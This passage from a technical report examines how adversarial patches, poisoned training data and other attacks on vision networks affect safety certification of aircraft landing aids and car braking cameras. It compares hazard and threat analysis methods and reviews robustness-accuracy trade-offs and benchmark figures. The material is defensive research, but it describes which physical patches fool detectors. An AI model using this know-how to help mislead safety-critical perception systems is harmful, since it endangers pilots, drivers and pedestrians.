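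Security may not be prominent in the rules that result. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, divides its framework into four themes: AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. Robustness testing comes under AI assurance, and cyber threats appear mainly in a question about monitoring after deployment. The paper is only four pages long, so this is weak evidence. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking list one of the two Part-IS regulations among those concerned, so EASA may intend to handle part of the problem through organisations' security duties.

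EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments open until August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. With advanced automation, the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. For the landing aid, that would remove the pilot who can look out of the window and see that the guidance is wrong.

### A pattern beside the runway

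Suppose someone lays a large printed pattern on the grass near the start of a runway, and the network then places the runway some way to the left of its true position. The guidance would steer the aeroplane towards the grass.

The security team first has to decide whether this attack is its responsibility. It clearly would be if the attacker had altered the video signal inside the aeroplane, and authenticating the signal would then be a suitable control. But laying a pattern on the grass involves no electronic interaction with the aircraft. The original DO-356 leaves the safety aspects of physical attacks to *aviation security*, which covers things such as airport fences and guards. Airport staff inspect the areas where aircraft move, but they may not recognise a pattern as a threat, and it could also lie in a field outside the fence.

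EASA's objective IS-01 gives the team a better reason to include the pattern, because its suggested description of evasion covers manipulating the algorithm's inputs and doesn't mention electronic access. If the team takes this view, the threat condition is "the system shows wrong guidance and marks it as valid". Wrong guidance marked as invalid would be a nuisance, but the pilot would know to ignore it.

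Next, the safety team rates the severity. In daylight and good visibility, the pilot can see the runway and correct the approach, which supports a fairly low rating, but the short time left before landing is a reason for a higher one. A rating for one aeroplane also does not reflect that the same pattern could mislead every aeroplane that uses this network and lands there.

The severity then determines how often the failure may happen, and the two assessments diverge at this step. Aviation has traditionally set numerical targets for hardware failures but relied on rigorous development for software. Pai expects authorities to require both numerical targets and rigorous development for learned components. EASA already asks for performance metrics that conservatively estimate the probability of each failure where a safety assessment needs numbers.

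A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so Pai describes its errors as systematic. The randomness comes from which inputs the aircraft happens to meet. Let 1(x) be 1 if the network gets input *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let Pr(x) be the probability that *x* occurs in service. The probability of failure is then

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x),

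where the sum runs over all possible inputs. An attacker at run time does not change 1(x), since the network stays the same, but does change Pr(x), much as an intruder can change how often a reactor overheats. The estimate from ordinary testing therefore no longer holds, even if the tests were perfect.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots on the ground when they approach a "No Entry" sign. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. From this limit, Pai derives a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for the learned component. The system looks for each sign in 12 images and confirms the sign only if enough of them contain a detection.

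Suppose the system needs to detect a sign in at least 6 of 12 images, and the network misses it in 10% of images, independently. The probability of 7 or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well within the target, so a network with a fairly high error rate per image can still meet the target. But an adversarial sticker on the sign appears in all 12 images. If the sticker causes a miss in one image, it may well cause misses in most of the others, which would remove most of the benefit of using 12 images.

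The landing aid also tracks the runway over many images, so the safety team needs a robustness figure per approach and would get little help from one per image. The figure should give the share of attacked approaches in which the system shows wrong guidance as valid. The team would also need to know the test conditions, such as the size and position of the patterns and how much the attacker knows about the network.

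A team cannot calculate an acceptable attack success rate from the safety target, because nobody knows how often attackers will try. If attackers target a share *a* of approaches and succeed in a share *r* of those, the rate of dangerous approaches from attacks is *a* × *r*. Almost any value of *r* is acceptable if the team assumes that *a* is tiny, but if it assumes that someone will attack every approach to one particular runway, *r* itself has to meet the target, which is probably beyond any present network. The team therefore has to set the acceptable value of *r* by judging the severity and difficulty of the attack, much as car makers do with their feasibility ratings.

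The team could also reduce the consequences of a successful attack. Where the airport has a radio-based landing system, the aeroplane could compare that system's guidance with its own and mark its own as invalid if they disagree. A second neural network that uses the same camera would be a poor substitute, because EASA asks applicants to check that redundant items have uncorrelated errors, and one pattern may fool both networks. Monitoring for unusual conditions may not help much either, because the system is meant for daytime approaches to paved runways in clear weather, and an attack could happen in those conditions.

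In practice, the applicant would have to propose the robustness figure and the authority would have to accept it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that EASA handles early applications through special conditions and certification review items based on the concept paper. The FAA agrees on the evidence case by case in documents called issue papers. It has approved one for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function that only advises the pilot.

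Both routes let an authority ask for a robustness figure now, before ED-324 or its successors address attacks. However, an agreement on one system does not set a common test for later applicants, so two makers of similar landing aids could end up with different figures, or with figures from tests that are not comparable.

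## Joint hazard and threat analysis of learned components

Much of the work on whether attacks threaten a safety function is paper analysis. A team lists what could go wrong, rates each entry and decides which ones need treatment, often before there is a model to test. A good analysis can uncover a danger the team had overlooked, or show that a rating method gives useless answers for some kinds of attack. But it cannot show how often the danger will occur, and its ratings depend heavily on who chose them.

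Car makers can put the patched stop sign through both a HARA and a TARA, and the results depend on a handful of judgements.

### The braking camera in a HARA

VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), non-binding guidance from the German car industry association, sets out the steps of a HARA. Engineers first write an item definition, which describes the function, its operating states and its boundaries. They then look for malfunctions that could endanger someone, rate each hazardous event for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C), and write a safety goal with the resulting ASIL. VDA considers a HARA low-effort compared with other methods.

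Leaving aside the zero classes for negligible cases, the severity, exposure and controllability scales run from S1 to S3, E1 to E4 and C1 to C3. The top class on all three gives ASIL D. Each step down on any scale lowers the ASIL by one level, until only ordinary quality management is required.

A car that fails to stop at a stop sign may hit crossing traffic and kill someone, so the severity is S3. In many places drivers meet stop signs on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4. An attentive driver will probably see the sign and brake, so a team might rate controllability as C1 or C2, giving ASIL B or C. In a driverless car nobody can step in, so controllability is C3, giving ASIL D.

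Exposure becomes contentious once the team considers an attack. If the driving situation is "approaching a stop sign", exposure stays at E4. If it is "approaching a stop sign with an adversarial patch", exposure could drop to E1, which would lower the driverless car's rating from ASIL D to ASIL A for the same collision. The broader description is more sensible because exposure is meant to describe the driving situation, and the patch is a cause of the malfunction. Cracked solder joints are also rare, but engineers do not lower the exposure rating to account for their rarity.

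### The same camera in a TARA

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) explains the TARA with an example from ISO/SAE 21434. An attacker gets in through a car's Bluetooth connection and sends a false signal that turns off the headlamps at night, and the car hits a tree. The asset is the lamp signal, the property it loses is integrity, and the damage scenario is the collision. Analysts rate the impact from negligible to severe and the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high, then combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5.

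For the stop sign, the asset is the network's output and the impact is severe. Attack feasibility is harder to rate. ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods without prescribing one. One of them adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces the points. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

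The table applies this scale to three people who might put a patch on the sign. The level assigned in each row is invented for illustration.

| Factor | Expert who studies a bought car | Insider who has the weights | Person who downloads a working pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
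| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 28 | 18 | 1 |
| Feasibility | **Very low** | **Medium** | **High** |
| Risk value | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The risk values come from a formula that Ghosh (2024), in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, uses:

R = 1 + I × F.

Here the impact *I* is 2 for severe damage, and the feasibility *F* is 0 for very low, 1 for low, 1.5 for medium and 2 for high. If several attack paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example uses the highest feasibility. The risk from the patch could therefore rise from 1 to 5 as soon as someone publishes a working pattern, even though the car has not changed.

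Breier and Hou found the same instability in feasibility ratings for attacks on vehicle electronics. One such attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks new software. This attack can receive any of the four ratings, depending on whether someone has published the method and who has access to the car.

The standard's other two example methods are more stable, but only because they leave out most of the relevant facts. One uses only how the attacker reaches the system and rates every physical attack as very low. The other multiplies four scores for how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness. Breier and Hou calculate that a physical attack can score at most 0.91 under this method, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A team that classes the patch as a physical attack would rate it very low under both methods,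 even if the network missed every patched sign.

Smart card evaluators rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Breier and Hou point out that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. The distinction would suit adversarial patches well, since a patch may take months to design but minutes to copy.

### Ways to combine the analyses

The simplest approach is to run the two analyses in parallel and exchange results at fixed points. VDA goes further than ISO 26262's duty to communicate and recommends that the HARA be available before the TARA starts, so that the security team knows which functions are dangerous to lose. The security team then reports its findings to the safety team, which adds any hazards it had missed.

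The two analyses run on different schedules, however. According to VDA, a HARA is complete once every known hazard has a safety goal, while a TARA is a "living analysis" that never fully ends. A new patch attack could therefore reopen the HARA years after the car went on sale, when the safety team may have moved on to other projects.

Several methods bring the analyses closer together:

- **SAHARA** (security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment) adds a threat list to the HARA. Analysts rate the resources and know-how each attack needs and how critical its effects are, and pass threats that could injure someone to the hazard analysis.
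- **FMVEA** (failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis) extends a common reliability method in which engineers go through a system part by part, listing how each part can fail and what would follow. FMVEA adds the ways an attacker could make the part misbehave.
- **STPA-Sec** is the security version of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, model how the system is controlled, and look for control actions that could lead to those losses.

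SAHARA finds threats with STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types. An adversarial patch on a road sign has to go under "tampering", which STRIDE defines as modifying something on disk, in a network, in memory "or elsewhere". "Elsewhere" presumably includes road signs, but an analyst who applies the checklist to a wiring diagram could easily miss the patch.

FMVEA would put a stop sign missed in fog and a stop sign missed because of an adversarial patch in neighbouring rows, since the effect is the same. This makes it easy to see that one remedy, such as a map of stop signs, could help with both. But the method examines one cause at a time, so it is less likely to reveal a patch that works only when the sun is low.

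STPA-Sec probably suits learned components best. For the braking camera, the unsafe control action is "the car does not brake as it approaches a stop sign". Analysts then look for causes, which could include fog, a broken lens, an adversarial patch or poisoned training data. They can do this without first classifying each cause as a safety or security problem, the step at which the standards tend to miss the patch.

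There is some evidence for this advantage. Ghosh applied a TARA and STPA-Sec to the same camera-based object classifier, in an analysis first published with colleagues in 2023. The TARA started from seven assets, such as the camera's view, the raw image and the classifier's code. The STPA-Sec analysis also treated objects on the road as part of the system, and listed tape or paint on an object, projected images and adversarial images as possible causes. Ghosh concludes that STPA-Sec is better at capturing malicious interactions with the surroundings, but it has no built-in way of rating risk. The comparison involved one system and one research group, and another group might have included road signs in its TARA from the start.

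STPA-Sec also covers other companies' equipment around the model. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of analysis because attackers can reach a medical model through a connected sensor, phone or camera. In earlier work, the group examined 15 approved devices by hand and judged 11 of them susceptible to false data injected this way, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death.

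### Five network limitations in both analyses

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, published by Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner in April 2026, is the most direct attempt to apply both procedures to a learned component. It covers camera-based perception in cars that drive themselves at least some of the time. The workflow starts with one item definition for both analyses, identifies hazards and threats side by side, rates them, and ends with safety goals from the HARA and risk treatment decisions from the TARA.

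The workflow was applied to five limitations of neural networks. The table shows the main hazard for each, with examples of the matching threats and their ratings.

| Limitation | Hazard | Threat | Feasibility | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | An attacker puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | Medium | **High** |
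| Inefficiency | Late results delay braking or steering | Rapid scene changes slow the network | Medium | Medium |
| Lack of explainability | Failure modes stay hidden | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium | Medium |
| Implausible outputs | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | An object with an unrealistic shape misleads the car | Low | Medium |
| Lack of robustness | A crafted input causes a crash or missed detection | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium | **High** |
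| Lack of robustness | As above | Manipulated images poison the training data | High | **High** |

In the HARA, Pavlitska and colleagues assigned C3, the worst controllability class, to late results, hidden failure modes and crafted inputs. They assigned C2 to implausible outputs because a driver might regain control. They conclude that a limitation's importance depends on whether it is viewed in terms of safety or security. Implausible outputs matter relatively little for safety but more for security. Lack of robustness is serious for both, because attackers can exploit the same sensitivity to small changes that causes accidental failures.

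The HARA also produced a safety goal that requires robust perception "against adversarial manipulation". This makes resistance to attack a top-level safety requirement, which the vehicle standards do not do on their own. The researchers arrived at this goal because they had listed crafted inputs as a hazard. A team that reads ISO 26262 strictly would leave those inputs out and would never write the goal. The goal also gives no figure for how robust the network must be.

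The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They relied on their own judgement, without incident data or a check by several experts, and describe the analysis as deliberately qualitative. Its purpose was to find the limitations that most need investigation.

Some of the ratings are hard to defend even on those terms. The feasibility of the unfamiliar-object attack is rated medium because such inputs are rare, but rarity in traffic has little bearing on how hard it is for an attacker to place an object on the road. Another entry in the TARA, a data shift that causes missed detections, does not need an attacker. Poisoning is rated as easier than applying a sticker because images are easy to inject. That may be true of a dataset that accepts public uploads, but probably not of one that a car maker records with its own vehicles.

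The medium rating for the sticker, based on the attacker's need to get close to the vehicle, is just as uncertain. The sticker would get a very low rating under the standard's simplest method because it is a physical attack, but a high rating under the points method once a working design was public. The shared workflow is therefore more useful to other teams than the ratings, which they would have to redo for their own systems.

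### Reviews and ratings of published attacks

*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviews over 170 papers on attacks such as adversarial examples, backdoors and model theft. It introduces qualitative measures of how exposed a vehicle is to each attack and how severe the result could be. Ghosh's analysis examines a single classifier in more depth and follows the steps of a TARA, while Grosse and Alahi did not carry out a full TARA.

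Grosse and Alahi's review of 170 papers is useful for finding out what researchers have neglected, and they call for more realistic evaluations and more work on training-time attacks, whole systems and effective defences. But the review also reflects the interests of the researchers who wrote those papers. If they mostly study attacks on cameras because cameras are cheap, the number of papers on each sensor is weak evidence of which sensor attackers would choose.

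A rating error in Ghosh's study shows how easily a detailed analysis can go wrong. An attack that creates false images with lens flare scores 34 points, far into the "very low" range on the study's own scale, but the table lists it as medium. The error raises the attack's safety risk from 1 to 4. Ghosh describes the values as examples, so the error does not invalidate the method, but a car maker that copied the table would prioritize the wrong threat.

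Ghosh also proposes adding the model's robustness to the feasibility points, which is sensible because the standard's methods leave it out. In one worked case, a model with a good defence scores 17 points and the attack's feasibility is low. In another, where the defences do little better than guessing, the total is 9 and the feasibility is moderate. Robustness accounts for only one point of this eight-point difference, and the other seven come from the time and equipment the attacker needs. Ghosh argues that weak robustness reduces these needs too, but how much it reduces them is again a judgement.

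The proposed impact rating uses crash records from Michigan, which make it look more objective but don't necessarily make it less arbitrary. It multiplies severity by how often a type of road user appears in crashes, then adds recovery time in months and financial loss in millions of dollars. For pedestrians, these three terms are about 0.03, 4.65 and 259.9, so financial loss determines almost the entire rating unless an analyst rescales the terms.

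Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to estimate which attacks people would actually use. They scored the physical attacks that researchers had reported from 2017 to 2023 and ranked eight categories. Printed images, flat patches and camouflage stickers ranked as the greatest risks in daily life. They point out that a high success rate in an experiment does not make an attack likely, because cost, visibility and difficulty of deployment may deter attackers. Their ranking supports including the stop sign patch in an analysis, but it does not provide a rate of attacks per hour.

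### The hazard rate under attack

A safety engineer would ideally like to combine the HARA and TARA into one figure for how often the car dangerously misses a sign. The formula is simple. Let *n* be the number of ordinary signs the car meets per hour and *m* the probability that it misses one. Let *a* be the number of attacked signs it meets per hour and *s* the probability that the attack succeeds. The rate of dangerous misses is then

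λ = n × m + a × s.

The analyses do not supply these numbers. Neither an ASIL nor a TARA's risk value contains *a*.

Some invented figures show how demanding the formula is. Suppose the target is at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, and an attack succeeds half the time. Even if the car never misses an ordinary sign, attacks can use up at most the whole target, so

a ≤ 10⁻⁷ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

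This is one attacked sign in five million hours of driving, and no statistic supports such a figure.

The limit is also easier to exceed than it looks. If a million cars use the same network and each drives 300 hours a year, the fleet drives 300 million hours, and the limit allows 60 encounters with attacked signs in that time. A single patched sign on a busy road could cause that many in a day.

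The probability of missing an ordinary sign is hard to estimate too. VDA notes that there are no statistically sound failure probabilities for software functions, so engineers generally use software fault trees without numbers. But a developer can narrow the estimate of *m* by collecting more ordinary driving data. More driving data does not narrow the estimate of *a*, because past attacks are a poor guide to what an attacker will do next. The success probability *s* can be measured for particular attacks, but lowering it may also change *a*, because attackers may give up on a hardened network or try harder with a different pattern.

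A qualitative TARA can rank threats and direct money to the worst ones without this calculation, which is roughly how Pavlitska and colleagues defend their approach. This is reasonable for deciding what to work on first, but it does not help an engineer decide whether the remaining risk is low enough, because "medium feasibility" could mean one attack a year or a thousand.

Another option is to assume a pessimistic attack rate and calculate how often attacks could be allowed to succeed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people patch ten signs a year, each patch stays up for a week, and 100 cars from the fleet pass each sign every day. The fleet then meets 7,000 attacked signs a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. To stay within the target, attacks could succeed at most 0.4% of the time. The figure of ten signs is still a guess, but a reviewer can challenge it, and the car maker can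 revise it if reports of patched signs come in.

The strictest approach treats the attack as certain. The team assumes that the patch is on the sign and requires the car to stop anyway, perhaps with the help of a map. This removes *a* from the argument. It also fits the HARA well, because engineers already rate a hazardous event assuming that the malfunction has occurred.

However, a team cannot treat every conceivable attack as certain. Someone could cover the sign completely, remove it or tamper with the map as well, and no car could handle every combination. The team therefore has to state which attacks the requirement covers, for example patches up to a certain size made by someone who knows the network's weights. The TARA can help the team choose these limits, even though its ratings cannot provide the missing rate.

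## What adversarial robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Training the braking camera's network to withstand the attacks a team has selected usually makes it somewhat worse at recognising ordinary signs and pedestrians, which is probably why ISO/IEC TR 5469 uses the word "contradictory". The loss varies widely between methods and tasks. Some recent detectors lose almost no accuracy, at least when the attacks alter the image only faintly.

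### Adversarial training and certified methods

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to reduce the average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. *Adversarial training* reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each image instead. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

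where L is the loss and E is the average over images *x* with labels *y*. The inner maximum stands for the attacker, who looks for the alteration δ that raises the loss most without exceeding the limit ε. The outer minimum stands for the developer, who looks for weights that keep even this loss low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. The training program calculates which direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss, makes a small change in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this several times. It then updates the weights using the altered images. The extra steps slow training. The network also becomes robust mainly to the kind of alteration used in training, so training against faint changes to the whole image may give little protection against a bright patch.

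Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may find a worse alteration. *Certified* methods come with a proof that no alteration within the limit changes the answer. In *randomized smoothing*, the network classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and the most common label wins. A small alteration can shift the vote only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share *q* of the votes, the answer is safe against any alteration with an ℓ2 size below

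R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *q* = 0.99, R is about 0.58. An attacker who spreads that over a million pixel values can change each by less than a fifth of one brightness step. A printed patch is far outside the guarantee.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognise noisy images, and slows processing, because every camera frame needs many passes through the network. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves certified detectors out of its comparison for roughly these reasons.

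*Lipschitz* networks get their guarantee from their design. A network *g* is 1-Lipschitz if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

for every δ, which means that a small change in the input can cause only an equally small change in the output. If every layer has this property, the whole network has it too. When the winning label leads by a wide enough margin, no small alteration can reverse the result. The share of images that the network classifies correctly with such a margin is its certified robust accuracy, which *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes as a conservative stand-in for the true robust accuracy.

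These proofs are harder for detectors. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) explain that a detector also has to place boxes and discard overlapping ones, and that the mathematics doesn't yet cover those steps well. Their own Lipschitz detector therefore has no certificate.

Guaranteeing safe behavior can greatly reduce accuracy, even in small networks. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained controllers that provably never drive a robot forward into an obstacle its laser scanner has registered. Ordinary training gave about 83% to 86% accuracy with the better settings. None of the certified controllers reached 80%, which earlier trials on the physical robot suggested it needed. Under the strictest definition of an obstacle, they got only about half the cases right.

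### The trade-off theorems and the reply

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which high accuracy rules out high robustness. In a loose road-sign version of the task, one strong cue, such as the sign's outline, is right 95% of the time, and faint alterations cannot change it. Thousands of weak cues, such as slight differences in texture, are each almost useless alone, but their average is right more than 99% of the time.

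In the formal version, the label *y* is +1 or −1. The strong cue equals *y* with probability *p*, and each of *d* weak cues is a normally distributed number with mean ηy and variance 1. With 10,000 weak cues, η = 0.03 is enough for 99% accuracy. An attacker who can shift every cue by 0.06 can then make the weak cues look as if they came from the other class. By the theorem, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most *e* has a robust accuracy of at most

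e × p / (1 − p).

When the strong cue is correct for 95% of signs (*p* = 0.95), a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The classifier errs on only 1% of all signs, so it must correctly classify at least four-fifths of the 5% whose strong cue is wrong. It can do so only by relying on the weak cues over the strong one. If an attacker shifts the weak cues on a sign whose strong cue is correct, the sign looks just like one of that 5%, so the classifier relies on the weak cues at least four-fifths of the time and gets the sign wrong. It is therefore right for at most a fifth of the remaining 95%, which is 19%.

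More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the task itself. But the theorem assumes that no cue is both fully reliable and hard to alter, and that the attacker can shift each weak cue by at least 2η. It proves that such tasks can exist, but not that recognising stop signs is one of them.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

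robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary. This identity holds for any classifier and any data, so it doesn't show that one kind of error has to rise when the other falls. Its main use is in training. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from it, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever the output for an image differs from the output for its worst permitted version. The developer chooses the weight of the penalty.

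Accuracy and robustness conflict in one example, where points lie on a line divided into segments that alternate between two classes. Each segment is only as long as the distance an attacker can move a point. A classifier that learns the segments perfectly makes no ordinary errors, but the attacker can flip every answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. The conflict depends on the classes lying so close together that an attacker can move a point from one to the other.

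In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the nearest training image of a different class to check whether real images lie that close together. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the classes were well separated.

| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance to another class |
|---|---|---|
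| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.224 |

They then proved that a classifier can be both fully accurate and fully robust if the classes are at least 2*r* apart and the attacker can move an image by less than *r*. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. After the attack, the image is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other. The result does not apply to the task built by Tsipras and colleagues because its noisy cues make the two classes overlap.

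The reply also has weaknesses. It assumes that the images in a dataset represent everything a camera might see, and the classifier in the proof requires access to every possible member of each class. The ℓ∞ distance also makes it easy for two images to count as far apart, since a large difference in a single pixel value is enough. The result provides little reassurance about patches, where the attacker can turn black pixels white. Li and colleagues consider it an open question whether robustness to physical attacks inherently reduces accuracy.

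On balance, Yang and colleagues have the better argument for faint alterations, and their experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy in practice comes from poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones, compared with 93.8% of new ones for a standard network. On SVHN, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This raised one TRADES network's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both figures rose, the original network was almost certainly not at a theoretical limit.

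### RobustBench figures for image classifiers

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks hardened classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and accepts results from adaptive attacks that lower this accuracy further. It excludes most defences that rely on randomness, because these often only make attacks harder to compute. Its newest entries date from 2024.

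| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Standard ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Hardened ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The fairest comparison is between the two ResNet-50 networks, which share an architecture. The hardened one is 12.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. The 1.1-point drop in the CIFAR-10 rows probably understates the loss, because the robust network there is much larger than the standard one. The Swin-L network is more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 even on ordinary images because it is a larger and newer design.

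Both ordinary and robust accuracy have improved over time. The original TRADES network, from 2019, scored 84.92% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 53.08% under attack. Its ordinary error was therefore 15.1% and its boundary error 31.8%. For the most robust network, these errors are 6.3% and 20.0%. Much of the progress comes from larger networks and extra training images, often generated by other models.

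Another approach, described in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), mixes the outputs of a standard classifier and a hardened one. The mixture reached 95.23% ordinary accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it needs enough computing power to run both networks.

The best CIFAR-10 classifier still misclassifies about one image in four when an attacker makes changes that a person would barely notice, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

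### Object detection and segmentation

The braking camera uses a detector, which has to find objects as well as name them. Detectors are usually scored by average precision, which is higher when they find more of the objects and raise fewer false alarms. In the table, a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. The first three rows come from Lébé and colleagues and the last two from Li and colleagues. All the attacks are white-box.

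| Dataset | Attack | Hardening | Ordinary score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | Makes objects vanish, ℓ2 limit 5 | Adversarial training | 78.7 → 64.1 | 0.9 → 33.1 |
| KITTI (road scenes) | Makes objects vanish, ℓ2 limit 1 | Lipschitz layers | 79.8 → 76.8 | 32.7 → 75.9 |
| LARD (runways) | Makes objects vanish, ℓ2 limit 1 | Lipschitz layers | 95.1 → 94.8 | 16.0 → 47.7 |
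| Inria (people) | Patch on each person | Adversarial training with patches and faint noise | 96.2 → 95.4 | 37.3 → 77.6 |
| Rendered people | Patterned clothing | As above | 86.4 → 92.5 | 0.2 → 60.2 |

The loss in ordinary accuracy varies by dataset. On KITTI, a Lipschitz detector with a looser limit scored 80.0 on ordinary images, slightly higher than the standard detector. On Pascal VOC, the Lipschitz detectors lost between 14 and 22 points, and Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on such varied images. A braking camera's task is more like KITTI, which has three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian), so the KITTI result is encouraging.

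The test allowed an attacker to make only small changes to the image. An ℓ2 limit of 1 permits changing a single pixel value from black to white, or every value in these large images by about a seventh of a brightness step. This was enough to cut the standard runway detector's score from 95.1 to 16.0. A printed pattern beside the runway would exceed the limit many times over, so the score of 47.7 is very weak evidence of how well the landing aid would resist one.

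The patch and clothing tests are closer to the case of the man in the patterned jacket next to the robot arm. Li and colleagues trained on images that combined small, strong patches with faint noise everywhere. Both parts mattered, as training on square patches alone scored 35.4 under the patch attack, slightly worse than no defence. They applied the patterns digitally, but also ran the detector on four videos of people in real adversarial clothing, and it detected the people in most frames. The benefit depended on the detector's design. A transformer-based detector trained the same way scored only 16.8 under one of the clothing attacks.

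Inria contains only people, so the small loss there doesn't show whether the detector became less accurate on the other 79 classes it had learned. *IPG* (2025), another method of training with patches, lowered ordinary accuracy on the broader COCO dataset even though half of its training data had no patches.

Older results need more caution, because Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that earlier work on hardening detectors gave a false sense of security. They got much better results by starting from a network already adversarially trained as a classifier.

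*AdROD* (2026) shows how much a detector's performance on stop signs depends on training against the right attack. The experiments placed digital patches over one object per image. Two detectors were tested on stop signs completely covered by semi-transparent patches. One had trained on stop signs with solid patches, and the other on people with patches. The second did noticeably worse because both the object and the type of patch had changed. A car maker that trains on last year's patches should expect some of the same decline.

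Segmentation networks, which label every pixel as a category such as road, person or sign, show a similar pattern. They are usually scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) lists a hardened network that scores 75.2% on ordinary images and 34.6% under a strong combination of attacks. An undefended network of a different design scores 76.9% on ordinary images and 0.13% under a single attack. Hardening appears to lower the score on ordinary images only slightly, though the difference in design makes it hard to be sure.

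The benefit of adversarial training also varies with the data. *SegPAR* (2026) attacked adversarially trained networks by changing a small number of pixels. The training helped substantially on Cityscapes, a set of high-resolution street scenes, but only marginally on the smaller Pascal VOC images. The paper suggests that high resolution makes the search harder for the attacker. The attack also sharply lowered the scores for traffic signs, traffic lights, people and riders within about 200 queries, much sooner than RFPAR, another attack the paper tested. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) reports that ten steps of a white-box attack with a limit of 8/255 brought the score on Pascal VOC below 3%.

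### Fog, blur and noise

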